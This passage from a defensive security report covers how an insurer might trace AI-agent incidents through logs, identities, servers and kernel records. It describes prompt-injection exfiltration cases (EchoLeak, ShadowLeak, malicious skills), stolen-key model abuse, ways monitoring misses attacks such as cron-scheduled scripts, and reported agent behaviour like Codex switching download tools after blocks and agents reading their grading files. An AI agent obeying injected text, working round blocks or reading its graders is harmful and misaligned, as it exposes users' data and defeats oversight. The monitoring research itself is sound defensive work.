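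For the claims assistant, the rule should compare each account number in a draft with the claimant's own. Flagging every account number would be useless, because many legitimate drafts confirm where a payment will go. The comparison would have caught the hijacked draft before the handler sent it. It would also flag drafts about paying a garage directly, so the claim file has to include the garage's number for the rule to check against. Scanning is weaker if the model changes the form of the data, for example by writing digits as words, which is another reason to monitor reads.

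Cloud providers sell ready-made alerts for outputs. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* includes one for credentials in a model's response and a preview version of another for sensitive data "out of pattern". The second fires when an application returns a type of sensitive information it has not returned before. The claims assistant returns bank details every day, so the alert would probably not fire if it returned forty strangers' bank details. The alert also does not fire for a period after a customer sets up a new application. A third alert, for unusual access to an AI service, can fire on valid requests that differ enough from earlier ones, as might happen after a move to new servers. Microsoft gives each alert a severity but no detection or false-positive rate.

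### EchoLeak

On 11 June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Office programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. An email from an outsider could make Copilot collect internal data and send it out. Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune* that it was the first known attack on an AI agent that required no click. Copilot had access to emails, OneDrive files, Teams chats and SharePoint documents, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

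The researchers extracted data in a controlled demonstration, but there is no public evidence that a real attacker used the flaw, CVE-2025-32711. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Aim had warned Microsoft in January 2025. According to The Decoder, a first fix followed in April, new problems appeared in May, and the full repair took five months.

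The mail log and the Copilot audit log could have helped a customer look for such an attack. The mail log would show the outsider's email arriving. The audit log, as Microsoft now documents it, lists every email and file Copilot opened for a request, along with any sensitivity labels. An analyst could search for requests in which Copilot opened both an outside email and confidential files. Many legitimate requests would also match, such as one to answer a customer's complaint using an internal price list. The audit log also flags any resource in which Microsoft detected a prompt injection. That flag would probably not have helped here, because Copilot's defences failed to detect the malicious email.

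The audit log identifies prompts and answers by number and doesn't include their text, so it could show which files Copilot opened but not what it did with their contents. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) use EchoLeak as a case study of this gap in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* and conclude that investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the model's reasoning and the history of changes to Copilot's defences. Customers can't produce most of these records. GCVE's public vulnerability record tags EchoLeak as affecting an "exclusively hosted service", meaning that the software ran only on Microsoft's systems.

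Investigators also need old records. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period, such as Anthropic's 30 days, and extend it when an investigation needs more time. A customer with 30 days of records who heard of EchoLeak on 11 June could have searched back only to 12 May, after the first fix. With 180 days of records, the period for which Microsoft keeps audit records of other companies' AI applications, the customer could have searched back to mid-December 2024, before Aim's warning.

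A related flaw, ShadowLeak, would have been harder for a customer to find. It affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email could make the agent search the inbox for sensitive data and send it to an attacker's web address. The agent's servers sent the request, so it might not appear in any record from the user's browser or laptop, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August, again with no evidence of a public campaign against victims. An employer might have found the agent's reads in Gmail's access log, but only OpenAI could have recorded where the data went.

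## How can each action be traced to an account, an agent and a person?

The document store's log lists the forty reads under the claims assistant's account. The insurer also needs to know which agent used the account and on whose behalf. A log normally records only the identity that a system checked, so how much an investigator can find out depends on how each program proved its identity.

### The identities behind one request

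When the claims handler signs in, the login system gives her browser a token, a string that proves to other systems that she has signed in and expires after a few hours. The assistant's application has a service account, a non-human identity. It can sign in to that account with an API key, a long secret that it sends with each request. An API key works for anyone who has a copy, often until someone cancels it. The log usually contains an identifier for the key, so an investigator has to look up which program was given that key. If three programs share the key, the log can't show which of them used it.

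A delegated token lets a program act for a user within limits. For example, it might let the assistant read claim files on the handler's behalf for an hour but not change them. Many online services issue these tokens through a standard called OAuth, which is also used when an app requests permission to read a user's calendar.

An agent can also have its own certificate, a file that links its name to a public key and is signed by an authority the insurer trusts. The agent proves its identity with the matching private key, which it never sends, so someone who intercepts the traffic can't copy the key. An attacker who controls the agent's server may still be able to use it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to give every agent a distinct identity with its own keys or certificates, and to have both sides authenticate each other in every call between agents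 and services. They warn that attackers can steal keys that never change, are shared by several agents or are poorly protected.

### Acting as itself or as the user

The table shows how one read of a claim file might appear in the document store's log.

| What the assistant presents | Account in the log | Can the log identify the agent? | Can it identify the handler? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own certificate or service account | `claims-assistant` | Yes | Only if the application passes on her name |
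| The handler's own token | The handler | No | Yes, but the read looks like her own |
| A delegated token that identifies both | The handler, with `claims-assistant` acting for her | Yes | Yes |
| A key that three programs share | The key's identifier | No | No |

An agent with its own identity is easier to monitor because its activity doesn't mix with anyone else's. Google Cloud's *Persistence* page on roles granted by agents includes a sample record of an agent giving a user the power to manage stored passwords and keys. The record identifies the agent and its particular deployment, the network address, the new role and the user who received it, but not the person, if any, who asked the agent to grant it.

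Giving an agent its own identity can also let users exceed their permissions. Suppose a junior handler is allowed to open motor claims but not injury claims, while the assistant's account can open both. If she asks the assistant for an injury report, the store checks only the assistant's account and returns the file. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The log shows a permitted read, so detecting the problem requires checking whether the handler was allowed to open that file.

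If the assistant uses the handler's token, the store can apply her permissions and deny access to the injury report. But the forty reads then appear under her name, and only their speed would suggest that software made them. The engineer's token in Datadog's example creates the same ambiguity.

A delegated token that identifies both the user and the program acting for her avoids these problems. OAuth's token-exchange standard provides a subject field (`sub`) for the user and an actor field (`act`) for the program. The store can then allow access only to files that both may open. Its log will contain both identities only if its software records both fields, which the insurer should test before relying on the log.

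### When one agent delegates to another

Suppose the handler asks the claims assistant to check a repair invoice. The assistant passes the job to a repair-cost agent, which another team runs, and that agent reads the insurer's contracts with garages.

The chain starts with a token that names the handler as its subject and the claims assistant as its actor. The assistant can exchange this token for one that the repair-cost agent will use. In the new token, the handler remains the subject, the repair-cost agent becomes the actor, and the claims assistant moves to a second actor field nested inside the first. The contract store can then record all three identities. Under the standard, services must ignore the earlier actors in access decisions, so those names serve only as a record.

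Attribution can fail at several points in this chain:

- The claims assistant passes on its own token unchanged. The contract store records the claims assistant as the reader, and the repair-cost agent disappears from the log.
- The repair-cost agent uses its own service account. The log identifies that agent but loses both the handler and the claims assistant.
- The repair-cost agent saves the job for the night, when the handler's token has expired. The job runs under a scheduler's account, and nothing connects it to the afternoon's request unless the agent saved an identifier with it.
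- A garage's agent answers part of the question. The garage keeps its own logs, and the insurer may have no right to see them.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend prohibiting agents from starting unapproved delegations unless the delegation has an expiry time and a recorded grant chain, which lists who gave which authority to whom. In one of their scenarios, several agents jointly approve a payment or update a record, and scattered logs make it hard to find which agent caused an error. A grant chain would at least show which agents had authority over the payment.

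Even a complete chain doesn't show what anyone intended. For the hijacked request, it would lead correctly from the forty reads to the assistant and then to the handler, who had asked about only one car. The fraudster has no account in the chain, so the investigator needs the application's trace to connect him to the reads. That trace links the reads to the text hidden in his invoice.

### Warning signs in identity logs

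Some events in identity logs deserve a look before anyone knows who caused them. Each one also has ordinary causes.

| Signal | How an attack could cause it | How ordinary work could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| An account uses an AI interface for the first time | A thief runs models with an accounting program's key | The accounting team starts using an AI service |
| A dormant service account becomes active | Someone finds the key of an abandoned test project | A job runs once a year |
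| Requests come from a new location | A thief uses the key from his own computer | A handler travels, or the application moves to another data centre |
| An account impersonates others in an unusual way | An attacker moves from a weak account to a powerful one | Engineers change how they install software |
| An account or agent receives a privileged role | An attacker secures access that will outlast the stolen key | An administrator sets up a new project |
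| Attempts to list or run models fail repeatedly | Someone tests what a stolen key can do | A developer forgets to request a permission |

Google Cloud publishes a list of the detections in Security Command Center, its product for finding threats in customers' cloud accounts, and the list covers all but the last of these. Twelve detections apply to AI services in general. Five concern impersonation, three concern documents imported from outside, and the rest cover dormant accounts, new methods, new locations and access for outsiders. Another twenty use logs to monitor agents that run on Google's hosting service. These include six for risky roles or permissions, five for data leaving databases and four for agents that create login tokens for other accounts. A separate group monitors the programs that run inside an agent's environment.

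Google begins each detection's name with the attacker's likely aim, such as "Initial Access" (getting in) or "Persistence" (keeping access). Google Cloud's *Initial Access* page on dormant service accounts gives a general rule that defines "dormant" as inactive for more than 180 days, though the version for AI services may differ. A job that runs once a year would exceed that limit every time. Google Cloud's *Persistence* page on new locations describes a rule that uses the network address to estimate a caller's location. A thief who rents a server near the insurer's own would probably not trigger it.

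#### A new method in an AI service

Google's "New AI API Method" detection looks for unusual administrative activity in an AI service. A method is one operation that a service offers, such as creating or deleting a model. Google Cloud's *Persistence* page defines unusual activity as activity that is new for an account in a given project, folder or organisation, or that the account has not performed "in a while". Google doesn't specify how long that is.

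Suppose the service account that sends the insurer's monthly invoices suddenly creates a model. The finding would list the account, the method, the network address and country, the calling software, the key and the affected model. The analyst would then have to establish whether the account's real owner created the model and had a reason to. Google rates this type of finding low severity, which is sensible because any new project will trigger it. This one would still deserve quick attention, since sending invoices doesn't require creating models.

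#### An unusual chain of impersonation

On Google's cloud, an account with the right permission can impersonate a service account by obtaining a temporary token for it. Engineers use this to avoid keeping permanent keys to powerful accounts, but attackers can use it too. Suppose an attacker steals the key of an account that builds software. That account can impersonate one that installs software, which can impersonate one that manages the insurer's models. The attacker can then reach the models through two impersonations, even though the first account has no direct access to them.

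Google Cloud's *Privilege Escalation* page on multistep delegation explains how to read the resulting alert. The main account field shows the last account in the chain, which reached the AI service. A separate list shows the delegation chain, with the original caller at the bottom. An analyst who looked only at the main field would contact the team that manages the models, although the theft happened in the build system. Google advises contacting the owners of both the original caller and the last account, and checking everything in between. It rates the finding as medium severity.

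The page is unclear about which log the detection needs. The detection's name refers to "AI Data Access", but its description refers to Admin Activity logs. The difference matters because, as *Threat Detection for AI Starts Outside the Model* points out, Google doesn't collect Data Access logs for most services until the customer turns them on. Narasimhan and Ramanathan, who wrote the paper, work for Securonix, which sells security monitoring. A customer could find out which log is needed by running a harmless chain of impersonation in a test project and checking for the expected log entry.

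Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists Data Access logs as the source for all four detections of agents creating tokens for other accounts. Google enables the agent detections by default, but these four would not work if the logs were off. Another detection uses the same logs to identify an agent looking up its own permissions. Google rates the lookup as low severity if the agent was allowed to do it and high if it was not. It gives a medium rating when an agent is repeatedly refused permission to make changes across several services. Google still labels the agent detections as previews.

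Other security companies publish similar rules. One from Elastic flags an agent on AWS when its role calls a cloud service it has not called before. For the claims assistant, a first request to create user accounts would be more worrying than another routine read of a claim file. Narasimhan and Ramanathan describe rules that detect agents created by accounts that rarely create them, and repeated failures to list or run models. They warn that first-time users and unusual volumes are normal while a company introduces an AI service, so such rules need a baseline before they can justify urgent alerts.

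One of these signals on its own rarely shows who is responsible. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of AttackIQ, which tests security controls, says that an outside attacker working through an agent may behave much like a company's own agent pushing against its limits. He advises looking at what happened before and after the signal. If an agent's account lists models from a new address, gains a role and then starts copying files, theft is much more likely than if the account only fails to list models after a software update.

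### Stolen keys used to run models

People who want free or anonymous access to models can use someone else's account. Brucato (2024), writing for the cloud security company Sysdig, described an early case in *LLMjacking*. Attackers broke into a system through an unpatched flaw in Laravel, a web programming framework, and stole its cloud credentials. They tried to use these to access Anthropic's Claude models through AWS. Their tools could test stolen credentials against ten AI services, and Brucato believed they planned to sell the access.

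The attackers tested the AWS credentials by requesting an answer of minus one token. If the credentials had lacked access to the model, AWS would have returned `AccessDenied`. Instead it returned `ValidationException`, which meant the request was malformed. The attackers therefore learned, without running the model, that they had access to it. They also checked whether the customer was recording prompts and answers.

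The identity log recorded the test as a request from a real user account with a genuine key. The entry included the network address, the model, the error and a label for the calling software, in this case Amazon's Python library on a Windows computer. It did not include the prompt, which AWS keeps only in the separate invocation log. Brucato published a rule that fires whenever a model call produces this error, but a developer who mistypes a setting will also trigger it. The rule would be more reliable combined with two other signs, the check of the logging settings and the key's first use of a model, because a typing mistake is unlikely to explain all three.

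Brucato estimated the most a victim could be charged per day if attackers used AWS's whole usage limit for Claude 2 around the clock. At 500,000 tokens a minute and an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens, usage would cost $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day. Across four AWS regions, it would cost $46,080 a day. Sysdig's follow-up, *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, put the cost for newer models such as Claude 3 Opus at two to three times as much. CyberInsider, citing Sysdig's findings, reported that attackers made more than 85,000 requests to AWS's model service on 11 July 2024. By then they were also using stolen credentials to turn on models that victims had never enabled. An alert on that change could warn a customer before the bill grows.

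Brucato also found traces of OAI Reverse Proxy, a program that sends many people's requests through a pool of keys. Its developers say it won't use an AWS key if the customer records prompts. Turning on the invocation log may therefore deter some thieves as well as help investigators, at least until someone modifies the program.

Versions of the same program appear in Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group collected customers' credentials exposed in public sources, broke into the customers' AI accounts and resold the access with instructions for making illicit images. On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's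 *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants used stolen API keys to make thousands of harmful images with its Azure OpenAI Service. Some allegedly also had tools for using other companies' models.

An identity log would attribute those images to the customer whose key the group had stolen. The address would normally be the proxy's, so neither the key nor the address would identify the person who typed the prompt. The customer might notice requests from an unfamiliar server, or sudden image requests from an account that had previously produced only text. Microsoft learned more about the people involved through the lawsuit. After a court let it seize a website the group depended on, suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another.

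### The Salesloft Drift tokens

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, let companies connect it to Salesforce, a service where many businesses keep customer records. Each connection used OAuth tokens that let Drift read and write the company's records without a person signing in each time.

In August 2025 an attacker obtained tokens belonging to Drift's customers. Google's threat intelligence team reported on 26 August that the attacker had used them from about 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The team later said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The attacker searched the stolen data for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service, any of which could give access to other systems. On 9 August the attacker also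 used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August.

In a customer's identity log, the theft looked like Drift's normal activity. The tokens were genuine, and the application had permission to read the records. The log contained no failed password or request for a second factor, because someone at the company had approved the connection long before. An alert for an application's first use of an interface would not have triggered if Drift already used that interface every day.

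Some log entries differed from Drift's usual ones because the requests came through Tor, a network that hides a user's address. Others carried labels for general-purpose programming tools, such as `python-requests/2.32.4`, that Drift's own software would not necessarily use. The attacker also ran large exports and deleted the export jobs afterwards, but the logs remained. A company that knew Drift's usual addresses and software could have searched for requests that didn't match. It could not have identified the person responsible this way, because the token led back to Drift and perhaps to the employee who had approved the connection, and neither had made the requests.

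The stolen tokens worked without the chat agent, so the attacker didn't have to manipulate its model, and a record of Drift's conversations would have shown nothing wrong.

### Keeping a registry of agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a trusted registry that links each agent's identity to its authorised role. Operators should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running and deny access to any agent or key that isn't in it. The agencies don't specify how often to do this or exactly what each entry should contain. A useful entry for the claims assistant would include its owner, purpose, version, accounts, keys, permitted tools and the agents it may delegate to.

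Suppose the insurer's registry lists 20 agents, while the hosting platform shows 22 running, 19 of them registered. Three running agents therefore have no approved owner, and one registered agent is no longer running. The insurer should find out who started the three unregistered agents, and cancel the keys of the agent that stopped if nobody needs that agent. It should also compare the registered keys with those in its login and storage logs, because someone can use a stolen key without running an agent on the insurer's platform.

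Google Cloud automatically builds an inventory of the agents on its own hosting service and flags those that are inactive or have more permissions than they need. This inventory won't include a coding agent on an employee's laptop or an agent at another cloud provider. Agents can also create sub-agents, and a weekly comparison would miss one that runs for thirty seconds. The insurer could require the program that starts sub-agents to register each one and give it a credential that expires when its job ends.

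The agencies also recommend that agents prove they are running the expected, unmodified code and present fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged action. Such checks would make a copied key much less useful. A registry would have helped a Drift customer find every system Drift could reach, including email accounts the security team might otherwise have forgotten to check. A registry alone would not have blocked the Drift thefts, because Drift was an approved application and the attacker had its genuine tokens.

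## What do servers, AI chips and staff computers reveal?

An identity log can show that a valid account started a server, but finding out what ran on it afterwards requires records from the machine itself. Only the provider can see the chips behind the hosted claims model. Suppose the insurer also rents servers with AI chips to fine-tune and run its own small model for sorting incoming letters. It then has four kinds of server records to check, as well as the EDR data from staff computers.

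### Records from servers and chips

A cloud audit log lists requests to the cloud provider's management system, such as requests to create a server, open a firewall port or copy a disk. It might show that an account rented eight AI chips at 2 a.m., but not which programs ran on them.

A job scheduler shares a group of machines among many users. Its records normally include who submitted each job, the command, the chips and memory requested, the start and end times, and whether the job succeeded.

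A container is a running program packaged with the files it needs. It starts from a stored template called an image. Container events record each start and stop, along with the image's name and digest, a hash of the image's contents. Someone can replace an image and keep its name, so a check for changes has to compare digests. Some tools also record commands a person runs inside a container after it has started.

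Chip metrics are readings taken every few seconds. On Nvidia's chips, utilisation is the share of recent time in which the chip was doing any work, so a job that keeps only a small part of the chip busy can show 100%. The memory reading shows how much memory programs have reserved, and software that serves a model often reserves most of it at startup. Power use follows the actual workload more closely. None of these readings identifies the person responsible for the workload.

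| Record | Unapproved training job | Hijacked computing | Changed serving image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud audit log | An account rents chips for no known project | New servers in an unusual region, but nothing if the attacker uses existing ones | A change to deployment settings, if the cloud's own hosting service runs the model |
| Scheduler record | An unknown script or submitter | A job that downloads and runs a program | Usually nothing, because serving software runs continuously |
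| Container events | An image that nobody approved | A download command inside a running container | A new digest without a matching release |
| Chip metrics | Hours of steady load | Load without matching requests | Perhaps different memory or power use after a restart |

### Two jobs with the same utilisation

Suppose two jobs run on the insurer's chips one Saturday night. Job A is the weekly fine-tuning of the letter-sorting model. In Job B, a thief uses the training account's stolen key to train his own model.

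| | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Chip utilisation | 98% | 98% |
| Chip memory | 71 of 80 GB | 70 of 80 GB |
| Power | 655 watts | 660 watts |
| Submitting account | `letter-training` | `letter-training` |
| Container image | Approved | Approved |
| Code version | Matches the approved release | No match |
| Insurer's data read | This week's approved letters | None |

An alert at 90% utilisation would fire for both jobs, and an alert on unfamiliar accounts would fire for neither. To tell the jobs apart, the security team has to trace the load to its source. The chip's driver lists the processes using it, the container software shows which container each process belongs to, and the scheduler links the container to a job. The team can then compare the job's owner and code version with a list of approved work.

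This comparison fails if the submitter supplies the code version, because a thief can copy the approved one. The scheduler should hash the code itself. The hash covers only the files present when the job starts, but the job can download more code later. Engineers also need to run experiments that nobody has approved individually. Giving them a separate allowance with a time limit would avoid an alert for every experiment.

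### The ShadowRay campaigns

Attackers have hijacked servers through Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work over a group of machines (a cluster). Ray's job interface let anyone who could reach it submit a job without signing in. Ray's developers dispute that this is a flaw and say operators should keep Ray on a closed network, but public databases list it as CVE-2023-48022. In March 2024 the security company Oligo disclosed the first ShadowRay campaign, in which attackers used thousands of exposed servers to mine cryptocurrency and steal secrets.

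*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a new campaign by different attackers, which Oligo discovered in early November 2025. The attackers kept their malware on the code-hosting site GitLab until GitLab removed their account on 5 November. By 10 November they had moved to GitHub. When GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they opened another account within two hours. Infected machines fetched a fresh script every 15 minutes, so a change to the script reached every victim quickly. The campaign may have started in September 2024, more than a year before Oligo reported it.

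The attackers first sent a job that only contacted an address they monitored, to test whether the cluster would run their commands. They then used Ray's own scheduling feature to run malware on every machine in the cluster. One script counted the processors and chips and requested 60% of them, which would not have triggered an alert set at 90% of the whole cluster's capacity.

The clearest evidence was in Ray's job history, where Lumelsky and Elbaz found the attackers' commands, including reverse shells, which are outgoing connections that let an outsider type commands on a machine. One stayed open for 22 hours. The interface required no sign-in, so the history could not link the jobs to an account. The attackers also used the history, reading its error messages to find out why their scripts had failed. A cloud audit log would probably not have recorded these jobs, because they ran on machines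 the victims had already rented.

On one cluster, Ray's dashboard reported 0% chip utilisation while programs were using 23.9 GB of chip memory. Lumelsky and Elbaz attribute the mismatch to a miner running as a subprocess that Ray's reading didn't capture. A reading directly from the chip would probably have shown the load. The memory figure alone would not have proved theft, because a model waiting for requests also occupies memory at 0% utilisation.

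The attackers named some malicious processes `kworker/0:0`, a name normally used by a routine Linux task. These processes would look ordinary in a list of process names, but a real `kworker` has no program file on disk, so a record of each process's file would reveal the fake ones.

Lumelsky and Elbaz also found database passwords on compromised machines. One server gave access to a 240 GB archive of source code, models and datasets. A team that finds a miner should therefore investigate data theft as well as wasted computing time.

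Lumelsky and Elbaz's scans found more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand in 2024. Some of these are decoys set up to attract attackers, and they don't say how many of the rest were compromised. Oligo sells software that detects such attacks, but the article doesn't give a detection rate for it.

### Process trees on staff computers

When a program starts on a computer, EDR software also records which program started it, known as its parent. The record normally includes the time, the user's account, the program file and its hash, and the full command. Linking each program to its parent produces a process tree.

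Suppose one of the insurer's developers asks Claude Code to update a software library that the claims assistant uses. The tree might look like this:

```
terminal
└─ claude
   └─ bash
      ├─ git pull
      ├─ npm install
      │  └─ node setup.js
      └─ python run_tests.py
```

The agent started a command shell (`bash`), which fetched the latest code, installed the library and ran the tests. The installation started another program, `setup.js`, which may not have been visible to the agent. Everything ran under the developer's account, so without the `claude` entry the tree would look the same as if she had typed the commands herself. That entry lets an analyst separate the agent's work from hers, but the tree doesn't contain her instructions, so it can't show whether she wanted the library installed.

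Coding agents read files, install programs and try another command when one fails, as an intruder using an employee's account would. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers seven days of alerts from customers' Windows computers in June 2026. Of the cases in which Sophos' software blocked something a coding agent had started, counted by machine, 56.2% involved rules against credential theft and 28.8% involved rules against suspicious ways of running code.

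Many of the credential alerts came from programs that decrypted data stored by a web browser. In one, Claude Code used a package of skills called GStack to control a browser, and GStack decrypted the data through PowerShell, a Windows command tool. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but thinks the rule was right to block it, since password thieves do the same.

OpenAI's Codex behaved even more like an intruder when it tried to download Python from the official website. It used `certutil`, a Windows certificate tool that attackers often misuse to download malware. After Sophos' software had blocked several attempts over ten minutes, Codex switched to `bitsadmin`, which attackers misuse in the same way, and the software blocked that too. Analysts used to treat switching tools after a block as a sign of a human intruder rather than a simple script.

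Sophos doesn't report how many computers ran agents without causing an alert, so its percentages can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate. It describes the data as a short first look. CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, says that detection leads triggered by agents "grew at 2.5x the rate" of those triggered by people. In a second article, CrowdStrike compares the number of leads rather than their growth, saying that agents produce 2.5 times as many. Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026) gives the second version and dates it to the first quarter of 2026. A lead is only a reason to investigate, and neither version shows how many leads were real attacks.

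If a security team silenced these alerts by exempting everything a known agent starts, a hijacked agent would be exempt too. Sophos recommends adjusting some rules and keeping others, because some actions are risky whoever performs them. The insurer might allow package installations in a project folder but still block access to browser passwords. It could also look for suspicious combinations of actions. Elastic describes a Claude Code session on a developer's Mac that used a tunnel to make a local service reachable from the internet. The investigation also found a LaunchAgent, a file that makes macOS start a program automatically. Developers use both for ordinary work, but finding them together in one agent session is a reason to investigate.

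### Finding the agents, extensions and tool servers

The insurer can't judge whether an agent's commands are expected without knowing which agents its staff have installed. A local inventory should cover agent programs, editor and browser extensions, skills, and tool servers, which are programs that give agents extra tools. Many tool servers use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The inventory should record the computer, user, version and source for each item.

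Inventory software looks for known program names, running processes and settings files. Security Arsenal's *Numbat and AI Agent Observability* (2026) suggests searching for files such as `.claude.json` and `mcp.json`, which can list an agent's tool servers and may also contain unencrypted keys. One of Security Arsenal's sample queries copies the first 4,096 bytes of each file, so running it could put staff keys in the inventory. It would be safer to extract only the tool servers' names and note whether a key is present.

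Sysdig's detection rules first identify computers that have Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI. They then flag attempts to open sensitive files, other programs that access the agents' settings, and command options that weaken protections. Sophos found one such option in its data, `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which lets Claude Code act without asking the user for approval. An alert on this option would catch careless developers as well as attackers, but the insurer probably wants to know about both.

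Free tools are also available, such as Numbat, an open-source program from the AI company Perplexity that monitors agents on macOS, Windows and Linux (Ullrich, 2026). McRee (2026) presents Numbat as a response to the rapid spread of agents and MCP servers, and argues that monitoring has not kept up with them.

A weekly inventory, like a weekly registry comparison, will miss short-lived tools. Some tool servers also download their code each time they start, so the program can change while its entry in the settings file stays the same. A chat website requires no installation, and EDR doesn't cover an employee's own laptop. The insurer can close some of these gaps by updating the inventory whenever EDR records a new agent or tool server starting.

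### What the agent logged and what the computer did

An agent's log usually has one entry per tool call, but a single call can start many programs. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* reports that Sysdig found about seven processes for every action in an agent's log. The figure comes from a product announcement that doesn't name the agents or tasks measured.

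Independent measurements vary much more. *AgentLens* (Hong, 2026) tested ten frameworks (software for building agents) on the same 11 programming tasks and counted calls to `execve`, the operation that starts a program on Linux. The median number per tool call was 3.0 for CAMEL, 10.7 for AutoGen, 15.2 for SmolAgents, 51.6 for SWE-agent and 117.2 for MetaGPT. This isn't quite the same measure as Sysdig's, because one process can start several programs in turn. Seven is within the range but would be a poor baseline for most of these frameworks.

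The kind of tool matters too. Coding agents mostly run shell commands and read or edit files, according to *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026). A shell command starts at least one program, whereas an agent may read a file without starting any.

Failed commands are an equally unreliable sign of an intruder. Most of the frameworks in Hong's study had fewer than ten failed tool calls per run, but MetaGPT had a median of 118 and SWE-agent 181.5. A rule that takes a hundred failures to mean an intruder is probing the computer would raise a false alarm on a typical run of either. The choice of framework also explained about half of the variation in peak memory use, while the task explained only about 4%. The insurer should therefore build a separate baseline for each framework and rebuild it after a major update.

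#### Recording at the kernel

A program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel (the core of the operating system), to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Recording these calls produces a list of actions that doesn't depend on what the agent reports. On Linux, many tools record system calls with eBPF, which runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs.

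*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) compared records of system calls with agents' own logs. In one test, an agent had to find invented references in a bibliography. Its log contained one action, which ran a short piece of code, while the system calls showed 35 connections to a reference database. In a constructed attack, a skill told the agent to run a script that supposedly refreshed a cache. The agent's log would contain one successful command, but the system calls show a program opening the user's private login key and connecting to an outside server.

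Bühler and colleagues also tested whether fixed rules on system calls could detect malicious skills. The rules covered access to secrets, changes outside the agent's work folder, programs from untrusted places, attempts to gain extra privileges, and connections to unapproved hosts. They ran Codex on five tasks, each with a different attack. Each task was run five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. Codex carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and the rules detected 14 of those 18 attacks. In all four missed runs, a script added an attacker's address to the settings of Git, a program that tracks versions of code. The change stayed inside the permitted folder, and the agent never sent anything to the address.

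The rules raised no alerts in the 32 runs without an attack. With so few runs, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 9%, or 90 false alerts in 1,000 agent sessions. The uncertainty is greater because the runs repeated only five tasks, and the researchers had already put the model provider's address on the approved list. The insurer would have to build such lists for its own agents.

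Kernel records can also expose misconduct by an agent that produced a correct result. Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed every test. In 16 of them, at least one run included activity unrelated to the task. In six, the agent had read the files used to grade it.

#### Linking actions to the model's output

System calls show that a program read a file but not why. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes software that tries to add the reason. It reads an agent's exchange with its model just before encryption and just after decryption, and records system calls at the same time. It links the two by checking whether the agent or one of its child processes made the call, whether the call came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response, and whether the response mentioned the same file, address or command.

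Zheng and colleagues tested the software on a coding agent that followed a hidden instruction on a web page and sent the computer's list of accounts to an outside server. The software reduced 521 events to 37, and a second model judged the sequence to be an attack. The test shows that the links can work, but they don't report how often the second model is wrong. Bühler and colleagues warn that hostile text in a tool's output can also mislead a model that reviews an agent's work.

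The recording slowed the agent by an average of 2.9% across three tasks. Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown with their own tools, though their test could detect only large effects.

### What kernel records miss

An agent can schedule actions to run after it has stopped. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that wrote a malicious script and told cron, Linux's task scheduler, to run it every hour. When cron started the script, the process was not a descendant of the agent, and the delay was far longer than AgentSight's time window. An analyst using the process tree would have found a suspicious connection but nothing linking it to the agent.

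Bao and colleagues solve this by attaching a label to every file the agent writes. Any other program that opens or runs the file inherits the label, which leads back to the original exchange with the model. Their software traced the cron attack and slowed the agent by 4.5% to 8.0%. They have not measured how often the labels are wrong. If many programs read a labelled file, the label could spread to a lot of unrelated activity.

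Software that checks a computer at intervals can miss agents and tool calls that last only seconds. In *TraceLab* (2026), 70% of Claude's tool calls took less than a second. A monitor that lists the running processes every 30 seconds has less than a 2% chance of detecting a process that lasts half a second, and about a one-in-three chance of detecting a container that lasts ten seconds. Kernel recording avoids this problem because it records every program start. The record can still disappear with the container or server, so the recorder has to send it elsewhere immediately.

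An attacker with full control of a machine may be able to switch the recorder off. Sysdig says a compromised agent can't tamper with its kernel records, but this is the company's own claim. A recorder that suddenly stops reporting should raise an alert, although a closed laptop will look the same at first.

Actions on a remote service leave the least evidence. When the claims assistant saves a draft in a hosted mail system, the kernel on the insurer's server records a connection to the mail provider. That connection would look much the same if the assistant had instead created a rule to forward all mail to a stranger. Software like AgentSight might capture the request before encryption, but only the mail system's records can confirm the result. If the agent runs on a provider's servers, as in the ShadowLeak attack, the insurer's computers may have no record of its actions.

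## What does network traffic reveal?

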